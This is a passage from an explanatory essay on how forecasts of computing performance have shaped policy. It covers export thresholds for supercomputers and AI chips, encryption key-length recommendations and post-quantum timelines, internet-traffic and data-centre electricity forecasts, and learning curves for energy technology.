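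GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) made the harshest criticism, calling the whole system ineffective. Clusters of ordinary networked computers, built from parts anyone could buy, had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the threshold was 28,000. Officials had chosen that threshold because they expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001, and they had left clusters out of the calculation. Their justification to Congress was supposed to cover every significant military use up to the new threshold, but it mentioned 22 applications, while the study they relied on listed 172.

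A cluster's rating does overstate its usable performance. Goodman and colleagues had noted that the networks joining workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside an integrated supercomputer, so clusters suited problems that split into nearly independent pieces. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Even so, many military problems did split up that way, and a rule about single machines could not prevent that work, whatever its threshold. Computing performance had kept growing much as everyone expected, but denying someone a fast computer no longer denied them fast computing.

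The last big increase in the control threshold, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, rested on a bad forecast that 32-processor Itanium servers would soon be common. GAO reviewed the increase in *Export Controls* (2002) and called the decision "analytically weak". According to IT World Canada, GAO found that only one of ten companies surveyed, Unisys, had such a machine, and that Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had released nothing with more than 16 processors.

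### The 2,000 MTOPS law and the Power Mac

Until 1997 the executive branch set the thresholds by regulation and could change them by itself. After the Russian sales, Congress put a threshold into law. Section 1211 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department and three others had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. American officials also had to check afterwards that each machine was where it was supposed to be.

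The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months. If performance doubles every 15 months, computers get about a third faster during that wait.

Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer released in 1999, used a Motorola chip with a high MTOPS rating for its clock speed. At 400 megahertz the chip was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, while Intel's 733-megahertz Pentium III was rated at 1,710. An Apple advertisement, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, said that a personal computer had been "classified as a weapon by the US government", whereas Pentium PCs were harmless. PCs with AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon, rated at 2,130, were also over the export limit.

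Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* repeats the common account that the Pentagon banned sales of the machine in 50 countries. The rules that GAO describes were milder. To sell to a civilian customer in a tier 3 country, the seller had to notify the government and wait ten days. The seller needed a licence only if the customer was military or a government department objected. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS for tier 3 countries, nearly half of them for China. Only about 3.4% needed a licence because of a possibly sensitive buyer or use. In July 1999 the administration announced that the notification level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but a statutory waiting period kept it at 2,000 until January 2000, so for a few months the rules still covered a desktop computer.

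In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard for them existed, but he kept them because the law required it. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in early 2002 officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer advanced enough to be controlled. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 provisions.

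### A new unit in 2006

By then GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had all called for dropping the MTOPS metric, but they disagreed about a replacement. CSIS argued that no measure would work because a high-performance computer was no longer a single machine. Defenders of MTOPS answered that an imperfect benchmark was better than none and that it gave everyone a common scale.

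In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export control group that includes the United States, adopted a new metric called "adjusted peak performance". The United States followed in April 2006 with a threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). The metric counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision that scientific simulation usually needs, and gives specialized vector processors a weight of 0.9 and ordinary processors 0.3. A cluster of commodity chips therefore scores a third of what a traditional vector supercomputer of the same raw speed would. The vector unit in Apple's Power Mac G4 would have scored zero because it worked on shorter numbers.

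The switch to adjusted peak performance made the metric better at singling out supercomputers, at least of the older kind. McLoughlin and Fergusson report critics' objection that any such switch would merely replace one measure of relative speed with another, and the new metric did not settle it. The switch also tied the rule to higher-precision arithmetic, but developers train large AI models mostly using numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which adjusted peak performance ignores.

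### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022, the Commerce Department introduced a new metric to keep advanced AI chips from China. The metric was a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so that a chip gained no advantage from using shorter numbers. A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The department included the second condition because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

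Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered a similarly modified version of its next chip, the H100, as the H800. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection speed from the rule, kept the 4,800 line, and added a measure of performance per square millimetre of silicon to stop companies from avoiding the limit by selling many small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under a lower cut-off of 2,400 that applied to less dense chips. The H20 could read its memory faster than the H100 could, and fast memory makes a chip good at running trained models.

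This failure differs from the one in the 1990s, when ordinary products exceeded the threshold whether or not their makers cared. Here, a manufacturer with a large market at stake designed products to stay below the threshold, reducing whatever the rule measured and keeping as much other performance as possible.

The purpose of the threshold had also changed. The old thresholds rose with the market to keep the United States a few years ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, rejected that sliding scale and said the country should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. A fixed threshold serves that goal without being revised, because each new generation of chips exceeds it by a wider margin.

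The threshold has shifted in practice. The government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to let sales resume. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for China case by case for chips scoring below 21,000, more than four times the original threshold. The chips' memory bandwidth, the feature that had made the H20 attractive, also had to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, qualified.

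## Recommended lengths for encryption keys

An encryption key is a secret number that locks and unlocks data. Officials could raise an export threshold when ordinary computers exceeded it, but nobody can lengthen a key after an eavesdropper has recorded the message it protects. Choosing a key's length means forecasting the computers and code-breaking methods attackers will have for as long as the data must stay secret. The forecast must also cover the years the system will be in use, because a message sent in its last year needs protection too.

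In a symmetric cipher, sender and receiver share one key. If attackers can do no better than try every key, which is called a brute-force search, a key of n bits gives them 2^n possibilities, and on average they find the right one halfway through. Each extra bit doubles the work. If computing power per dollar doubles every m months, protecting data for T more years requires

extra bits = 12T / m

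At the popular 18-month version of Moore's law, attackers gain one bit every 18 months, or 13.3 bits in twenty years.

### Ninety bits for twenty years

In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) made this calculation for business users. They started with how well attackers in late 1995 could break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's 56-bit cipher from the 1970s.

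| Attacker's budget | Average time to find a DES key | Length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 bits |
| $10 million | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 bits |
| $300 million | 12 seconds with custom chips | 75 bits |

"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" (1996) recommended keys of at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. Even with $300 million of custom chips, an intelligence agency would take about 70 days to find each 75-bit key. For data that had to stay secret for twenty years, the paper added 14 bits and rounded up to 90. It also applied the same rule to the past and calculated that a cipher introduced in 1975 needed 61 bits, which meant DES had been about five bits short from the beginning.

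The recommendation depended little on the exact rate of doubling. A doubling every year would have called for 20 extra bits and a doubling every two years for 10. After twenty years, those forecasts differ a thousandfold in computing power but by only ten bits in key length. Blaze and colleagues also noted that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key. The government's replacement for DES, adopted in 2001, uses at least 128 bits. That is 38 more than the 1996 recommendation, enough to cover another 57 years of 18-month doublings.

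Bitcoin mining provides a rough check on the 90-bit figure. Miners compute hashes, which is similar work to testing keys, and in early 2016 the whole network passed 10^18 hashes a second. If testing a key takes about as much computation as a hash, the network would have needed about twenty years to find one 90-bit key, so the recommendation held for its twenty years. By 2025 the network was a thousand times faster, which cuts the search to about a week. Much of that growth came from people buying more machines, which a doubling time for computing power per dollar doesn't measure.

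### The export limit and the DES machine

The paper also served one side of a political dispute. American rules generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys, and software companies wanted to sell stronger encryption abroad. *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), a notice published that February, reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had hired the seven authors to make the estimate. They could argue against the 40-bit limit without a forecast, because a chip on a $400 card could find such a key in five hours for eight cents, and two French students had already found one in a few days using idle computers at their school.

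From the start of 1997 the US government let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second.

That was a little lucky, since an average search at that speed takes four and a half days. The 1996 estimate for custom chips implied that the same money would buy an average search of less than four hours, which was about thirty times too fast. The estimate included the cost of the chips but not the cost of designing them. A thirtyfold error is equivalent to about five bits of key length, and it did not change the conclusion about DES. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits on key length.

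### RSA-129

All of this arithmetic assumes that attackers have no shortcut, which Blaze and colleagues warned was "a rash assumption". Shortcuts are normal in public-key systems, which encrypt with a key that anyone may know and decrypt with a private one. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can read the messages. Factoring methods are far faster than trying every possible divisor, so RSA keys have to be many times longer than symmetric ones.

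In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit RSA key and offered $100 to the first reader who could decrypt it. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. A team using about 1,600 computers, most of them lent by volunteers over the internet, finished factoring the key in April 1994, after eight months of work.

The estimate was too long by a factor of about 6 × 10^16. Doubling every 18 months for 17 years makes a computer about 2,600 times faster, and using 1,600 machines raises the speedup to about four million. The remaining factor of roughly 15 billion came from better methods.

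But much of the improvement in method was known in theory within a year. When Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published RSA in 1978, they estimated that Richard Schroeppel's method would factor a number n in about e^√(ln n × ln ln n) operations, which is 6 × 10^17 for the 129-digit number. At a million operations a second, that would take 19,000 years. The first estimate had evidently assumed a much slower method than the best one available. Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve of 1981, which the 1994 team used, then made an attack on this scale practical.

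The 1978 RSA paper recommended 200-digit keys, which by its formula would take 3.8 billion years to factor. Researchers factored a 200-digit RSA number in 2005.

### A growth rate for methods

In 2001 Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, tried to include better methods in the forecast. Their yardstick was the protection that DES had offered in 1982, which they took to be enough for commercial data at the time. They then let three things grow:

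- Computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months.
- Attackers' budgets doubled every ten years.
- Methods of factoring improved so that the work halved every 18 months.

For symmetric ciphers, Lenstra and Verheul left out the third term, so the required length in year y is 56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10). For RSA, all three terms together make attackers 2.7 times more capable each year, a doubling about every eight months. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key system, could use much shorter keys because nobody had published a comparable shortcut for breaking it. Lenstra and Verheul gave two lengths for these keys, one assuming no progress in methods of attack and one assuming the same 18-month rate as for RSA. The table shows the second, more cautious length.

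| Year | Symmetric key (bits) | RSA (bits) | Elliptic curve (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70 | 952 | 132 |
| 2010 | 78 | 1,369 | 160 |
| 2020 | 86 | 1,881 | 188 |
| 2030 | 93 | 2,493 | 215 |
| 2040 | 101 | 3,214 | 244 |

Public factoring records allow a partial test of Lenstra and Verheul's forecast. Researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, a 768-bit one in December 2009 and an 829-bit one in February 2020. By the standard formula for the number field sieve, the method used for all three, the 768-bit number was about 6,000 times as hard to factor as the 512-bit one, and the 829-bit number was only about six times as hard as the 768-bit one. Starting from the 1999 record, Lenstra and Verheul's rates would have put the record at about 820 bits in 2009 and about 1,210 in 2020. The forecast was close for the first ten years and much too fast after that.

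The forecast could still be good for its purpose, which was to estimate what a determined attacker might manage. Lenstra and Verheul had such attackers in mind, while academics set factoring records with whatever computers they can borrow. An intelligence agency that could factor 1,024-bit numbers would have no reason to publish that, so the public records are a proxy that can only understate the danger.

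### From estimates to retirement dates

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for US federal agencies, used estimates like these to schedule how long each key strength remains acceptable. It gives every algorithm and key length a strength in bits, meaning the length of a symmetric key that would be equally hard to break. 1,024-bit RSA rates 80, 2,048-bit RSA rates 112, and both 3,072-bit RSA and a 256-bit elliptic curve rate 128. NIST planned to retire the 80-bit level at the end of 2010, but gave users who were not ready until the end of 2013. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020), which compares national rules, lists the 112-bit level as acceptable until 2030.

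Lenstra and Verheul's figures implied retiring 1,024-bit RSA about a decade before NIST did, and 2,048-bit RSA around 2022. NIST had to allow for the time people need to replace equipment, as well as the strength of attacks, when it set its dates.

The latest schedule, unlike earlier ones, responds to the threat from quantum computers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, and the same approach breaks elliptic curves. Longer keys barely help, because the work needed to break them grows far more slowly with key length on a quantum computer than on an ordinary one. NIST therefore has to replace the algorithms, and in 2024 it published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable. Regenscheid (2026), presenting NIST's plans that March, said those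 with at least 128 bits of strength would stay approved.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's final plan in October. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, meaning that agencies use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. The 2024 draft exempted longer keys from the 2030 date, but the final version applies it to every approved key size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). A presidential order sets earlier deadlines for the most important federal systems. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that these systems must use post-quantum methods to exchange keys by the end of 2030 and to sign documents by the end of 2031.

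No quantum computer can yet break the encryption being replaced. The dates are early because attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a machine that can. Replacement is also slow. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) cites NIST's estimate that adopting the new algorithms everywhere could take 10 to 20 years. If secrets have to last 15 years and replacement takes 10, a quantum computer built within 25 years could expose some of them too early.

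### December 2026

The October timetable came under review within six weeks because of AI rather than a quantum computer. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said there was no immediate and widespread threat, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports. The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems. British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

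In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always been there, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but they now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

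NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but urgently needed to re-evaluate its projections. It also urged organisations to speed up the transition. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that a more aggressive retirement timetable will follow soon.

Outsiders have tried to work out which systems are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that doesn't require a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 1996 paper, wrote that a reliable source had told him the same about P-256, the most common of these curves. Soghoian reports both claims, along with Schneier's caution that cryptographers call a system "broken" well before anyone can read messages encrypted with it.

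The guidance still accepts RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. He also recalls that in 2005 the NSA was urging people to move from RSA to elliptic curves.

If Valsorda is right, the episode shows the limits of assuming that methods improve at a steady rate. Even at their more cautious rate, Lenstra and Verheul's figures put a 256-bit curve as safe into the 2040s. That rate assumes methods improve a hundredfold per decade, which is a sensible margin for better software and gradual refinements of a known attack. But a new idea can use up several decades of that margin at once. The 15-billion-fold improvement behind RSA-129 equals about 50 years of progress at that rate. An average rate also doesn't show when the next such idea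 will come or which system it will affect. The sixfold annual gain that Epoch AI estimates for AI training is the same kind of average.

New methods can also change how much protection each extra bit adds. On November 30 Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind several of NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that at the key sizes now in use the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. But it also found that resistance to quantum computers rises much more slowly with key size than people had believed. The panel still advised choosing the highest security level each application can support. It also recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems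 so that their owners can replace any one scheme quickly.

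## Forecasts of internet traffic and computers' electricity use

A forecast that is too high can leave builders with spare fibre-optic cable and power stations that cost billions, whereas a cautious forecaster can add plenty of spare bits to an encryption key at almost no expense. In the late 1990s, American officials heard two greatly exaggerated claims about the internet, one about its traffic and the other about its electricity use.

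### Doubling every 100 days

*The Emerging Digital Economy*, a US Commerce Department report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues published in April 1998, said that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". It credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest operators of the internet's long-distance links, or backbone. The report took the estimate from a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, a company that sold software for handling heavy traffic. In *Historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) told a mailing list of network engineers that Inktomi had attributed the claim to Mike O'Dell of UUNET.

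Reports of the doubling soon stopped naming its source. The Associated Press reported it as something "the government said". In February 2000 the telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), published a staff report, FCC's *Telecommunications @ the Millennium* (2000), which gave the same rate for data traffic in general and cited no source. The FCC's chairman, William Kennard, repeated the rate that day in a speech, which the State Department distributed as International Information Programs' *FCC Chairman Comments on Telecommunications Progress* (2000).

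The meaning had also changed. Odlyzko explained in a later message that for most of 1997 to 2001, O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network. Officials, however, were talking about traffic across the whole internet.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^3.65, or about 12.5, each year. After five years it has grown about 310,000-fold, while traffic that doubles once a year has grown 32-fold. The two forecasts then differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand.

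Coffman and Odlyzko, of AT&T's research laboratory, worked out the real growth rate in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1999). Traffic on the public internet roughly doubled each year in the early 1990s, rose about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, and went back to doubling each year in 1997. A 100-fold rise in two years is a doubling every 110 days, so the famous figure was about right for those two years. But Inktomi's data ended in 1996, and the claim had been out of date for more than a year when the Commerce Department published it.

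The table compares Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates of traffic on American backbones, from *Growth of the Internet* (2001), with what the traffic would have been had it doubled every 100 days from the same starting point.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | With a doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
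| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The ranges are wide because network operators kept their traffic figures private, so Coffman and Odlyzko had to work from partial data. Some of that data was good. At the public exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, the flow rose from about 500 terabytes a month in mid-1996 to about 1,200 in December 1997. Traffic there grew by a factor of 2.4 in eighteen months, while doubling every 100 days would have produced a factor of 44, a difference too large for any plausible measurement error to explain.

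Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users worldwide would have accounted for 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. A table in the Commerce Department's own report also showed that the number of computers connected to the internet rose by 52% in the year to July 1997. For traffic to grow 12.5-fold in that year, traffic per computer would have had to rise eightfold.

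*Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (Odlyzko, 2010) collects recollections from people who ran networks at the time. Many veterans of the large networks had stopped believing by the late 1990s that traffic grew tenfold a year, but they didn't say so in public. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession, and others because the number helped them argue for bigger budgets. At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet division was still telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, two years after AT&T's own researchers had published a figure of twofold.

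Coffman and Odlyzko proposed a kind of Moore's law for data traffic, under which traffic would naturally double each year. They thought this rate might last through the decade, but it held only until about 2002. Later in the decade, Odlyzko estimated growth at closer to 50% or 60% a year.

### The fibre glut

Telecom companies spent heavily on new cable in the late 1990s, and many of them went bankrupt after 2000. How much did the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days contribute to this?

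Industry executives repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every few months. Odlyzko quotes James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, who in 2000 cited a doubling every three or four months as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand. The head of a North Carolina trade association told the Richmond Fed that industry officials had been quoting a 90-day doubling. He added that "capital was readily available", which is a separate explanation for the spending on networks.

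In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko puts most of the blame for the crash on forecasts of internet traffic. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold and new equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold. He says people assumed an absurd growth rate for the internet and then wrongly applied it to the whole network.

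The fourfold figure is easy to reconstruct. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was doubling each year. Private data lines had 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls had the remaining 45% and were growing by 10%. Over four years that gives

0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 4.0

Using 12.5 instead of the 2 gives about 2,400. Somebody who believed the claim would therefore have seen a 500-fold increase in capacity as a shortage, as Crowe said.

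Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, concludes that companies swapped and leased too much fibre but did not dig too many new routes. By 2001 there were 19 national networks, but many had swapped or leased fibre along one another's routes, so several companies counted the same trench in their mileage. These swaps and leases made up more than half of the expansion. Three large entrants and two established companies upgrading their networks built most of the new routes.

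I find these accounts easier to reconcile than they look.

Hogendorn counts miles of route, whereas Odlyzko counts the data that all the strands along a route could carry. Most of Odlyzko's 500-fold increase came from better equipment at the ends of the cable, which would have multiplied the capacity of older cable too. Nobody has measured how much less the companies would have built without the 100-day claim. Cheap capital, a 1996 law that opened telephone markets to competition, and a strong wish to be first also encouraged them to build.

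The government's own decisions hardly depended on the figure. The Commerce Department used it to illustrate how fast the internet was growing, and Kennard used it to praise the 1996 law, which Congress had passed before anyone in Washington was quoting the figure. Officials did harm mainly by making the figure seem more credible.

### Half the electric grid

On 31 May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. Mills and Lovins (1999) reprint it before their argument about it in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*. Huber and Mills wrote that somewhere in America a lump of coal was burned for every book ordered online. They estimated, in a calculation quoted in American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo*, that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, about 8% of American electricity.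 Computers and chips outside the internet brought the total to 13%, and Huber and Mills thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade.

Going from 13% to 50% in ten years requires growth of about 15% a year, or a doubling every five years, which is slow for anything to do with computers in the 1990s. The starting figure was the bigger problem. Dividing 290 billion kWh among 100 million devices gives each one 2,900 kWh a year, or 330 watts running continuously. A desktop computer and its monitor drew perhaps half that when switched on, and most were off or idle for most of the week. Servers and network equipment raise the average, but there were far fewer of them.

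In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues replaced the estimate's assumptions with measured data where they could. They found that Mills's total for the internet was too high by a factor of about eight, which implies a share of roughly 1% of American electricity. A fuller count by the laboratory in 2001 put all office and network equipment at about 2%, or 3% with telecommunications equipment and electronics factories included. Even the growth that Huber and Mills expected would have raised that 3% to only about 12% after ten years.

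The correction did not stop the claim from spreading. Mills had written the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, a group backed by the coal industry, and in February 2000 he testified at a House subcommittee hearing called "Kyoto and the Internet". The argument was that a digital economy would need so much power that the United States could not accept the Kyoto Protocol's limits on greenhouse gases. Koomey wrote a rebuttal of the testimony, complaining that the analysis had become conventional wisdom despite his and his colleagues' efforts to refute it. Koomey (2002) later included office equipment among four examples of widely cited energy numbers that were misleading or wrong. The forecast probably had little effect on the US position, though, because the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining a climate treaty on terms like Kyoto's.

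A slide from a 2026 conference held by NASEO, the association of American state energy officials, contrasts the *Forbes* forecast with the roughly 2% of the country's electricity that data centres were using by 2010. The comparison is a little unfair, because Huber and Mills were also counting desktop computers and chip factories. But total American electricity use rose by only about a tenth over those years, too little for computing to have reached anything like half of it.

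### The line goes flat

Data centres, the buildings that house servers, had been growing quickly from a small base. At Congress's request, the Environmental Protection Agency studied them and reported in 2007 that they had used 61 billion kWh in 2006, about twice as much as in 2000 and 1.5% of American electricity. The agency expected their use to nearly double again by 2011, to more than 100 billion kWh, if current trends continued.

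This forecast was wrong even though it started from a sound measurement. In 2016 Berkeley Lab estimated that American data centres had used 70 billion kWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. The recession after 2008 had cut orders for new servers. Operators had also learned to run several virtual machines on one physical server, which used idle capacity, and companies were moving computing from badly cooled back rooms to large, efficient cloud facilities.

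Eric Masanet and colleagues found the same thing worldwide in a 2020 paper in *Science*. Between 2010 and 2018 the amount of computing that data centres did rose by about 550%, while their electricity use rose by about 6%, to 205 billion kWh. The two percentages imply the third quantity, the electricity needed per unit of computing:

1.06 / 6.5 ≈ 0.16

Electricity use per unit of computing fell by 84% in eight years, or about 20% a year, while the amount of computing grew by about 26% a year. Total electricity use was flat because these two trends happened to cancel out.

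This balance between computing growth and efficiency gains is easily upset. If computing grows by 40% a year and efficiency improves as before, electricity use rises by about 12% a year and doubles in just over six years. If computing still grows by 26% a year but the electricity needed per unit falls by only 10%, electricity use rises at about the same rate. A forecaster could not foresee either change from the flat trend in electricity use alone. Masanet and colleagues did not extrapolate that trend indefinitely. They thought known efficiency measures could offset one more doubling of computing, and urged governments to prepare for what would follow.

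Berkeley Lab's 2016 study projected that American data centres would use 73 billion kWh of electricity in 2020, almost the same as in 2014.

### The flat line breaks

Berkeley Lab's later estimates, sent to Congress in December 2024, show that data centres had passed that level by 2018, when they used 76 billion kWh. Their use then grew 18% a year, reaching 176 billion kWh in 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity. Much of the increase came from servers with specialized AI chips, which used less than 2 billion kWh in 2017 and more than 40 billion in 2023, not counting the power needed to cool them. Chips kept becoming more efficient, but AI developers were increasing the computing they used for training several-fold a year, and no recent rate of efficiency improvement could offset that.

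The laboratory now gives a range instead of a single trend line, and expects American data centres to use 325 to 580 billion kWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity. The low estimate requires growth of 13% a year and the high estimate 27%. At those steady rates, consumption in 2026 would be about 250 billion and 360 billion kWh respectively, so annual figures should start to show which estimate is closer well before 2028. Even the high estimate for 2028 is below the 13% share that Huber and Mills thought computing already used in the 1990s.

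In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres worldwide had used 415 billion kWh in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 billion in 2030, a growth rate of 15% a year. Its scenarios for 2035 ranged from 700 billion to 1,700 billion kWh. The lowest is below the central projection for 2030, so the agency allowed for the possibility that this trend, like earlier ones, would not continue.

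These wide ranges make planning difficult for electricity companies, which must decide now on power stations and transmission lines that will last for decades. Requests from developers are a poor guide to demand, because a developer may ask several utilities to supply the same project. If the demand does not arrive, households and other businesses can end up paying for the unused equipment. To shift more of this risk to data centres, Ohio's regulator ruled in July 2025 that large new ones served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

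## Learning curves in energy policy: solar and nuclear power

Electricity planners have to estimate both the cost of generating power and the demand for it. For new technologies, they usually forecast costs with a learning curve, which assumes that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. Solar panel costs followed such a curve for decades and have recently fallen faster than it predicts. Nuclear reactors in France and the United States became more expensive as their builders gained experience. The price of coal has had no long-run trend.

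### Paying for experience

In its 2000 book on learning curves, the IEA argued that governments could subsidise a new energy technology now and stop once it had become cheap. The book calls the extra money spent before the break-even point a learning investment. This is the difference between the new technology's price and the price of the established alternative, added up over every unit sold before that point. The book treats the total as an investment because later buyers recover it once the new technology is cheaper.

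The IEA based its case for government support on climate change, a cost that fossil fuel prices leave out. It expected markets to pick promising technologies without help if prices reflected all the costs, so it did not think a steep learning curve alone justified public money.

Suppose a technology costs $4 a watt when the industry has made one gigawatt of it, and must reach $1 a watt to compete. A learning rate of 20% means an exponent b of 0.322, so the break-even point comes at

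x = 4^(1/0.322) ≈ 74 gigawatts

or slightly more than six doublings. Buyers pay about $103 billion for the 73 gigawatts made in between, for which the established alternative would have cost $73 billion. The learning investment is therefore $30 billion. If costs keep falling at the same rate, later savings repay it by about 230 gigawatts, ignoring interest. Other learning rates give very different bills:

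| Learning rate | Break-even point | Learning investment |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28 GW | $14 billion |
| 20% | 74 GW | $30 billion |
| 15% | 370 GW | $109 billion |
| 10% | 9,100 GW | $1,600 billion |

Halving the learning rate from 20% to 10% multiplies the cost of reaching break-even by more than fifty. If the established technology becomes 20% cheaper in the meantime, the new one needs another doubling of cumulative production to catch up, and the cost rises from $30 billion to $51 billion. The IEA assumed a constant break-even price, which it thought good enough for a first estimate.

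Past experience narrows the range of plausible learning rates only a little. The book reproduces a survey of 108 cases in manufacturing firms, in which the average learning rate was 18%. At the extremes, costs fell by about 45% or rose by 7% or 8% with each doubling of cumulative production. The learning rate also depends on which cost the analyst measures. Between 1982 and 1997, it was 4% for Danish wind turbines but 18% for European wind electricity, because developers were also learning where to put turbines and how to maintain them.

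### Germany's feed-in law

By 1998 the world had put $3 billion to $4 billion of learning investments into solar modules, and the IEA thought $60 billion more would be needed. Germany began paying a large share of that in 2000. Its Renewable Energy Sources Act required grid companies to buy solar electricity for twenty years at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the going price. Electricity customers covered the difference through their bills.

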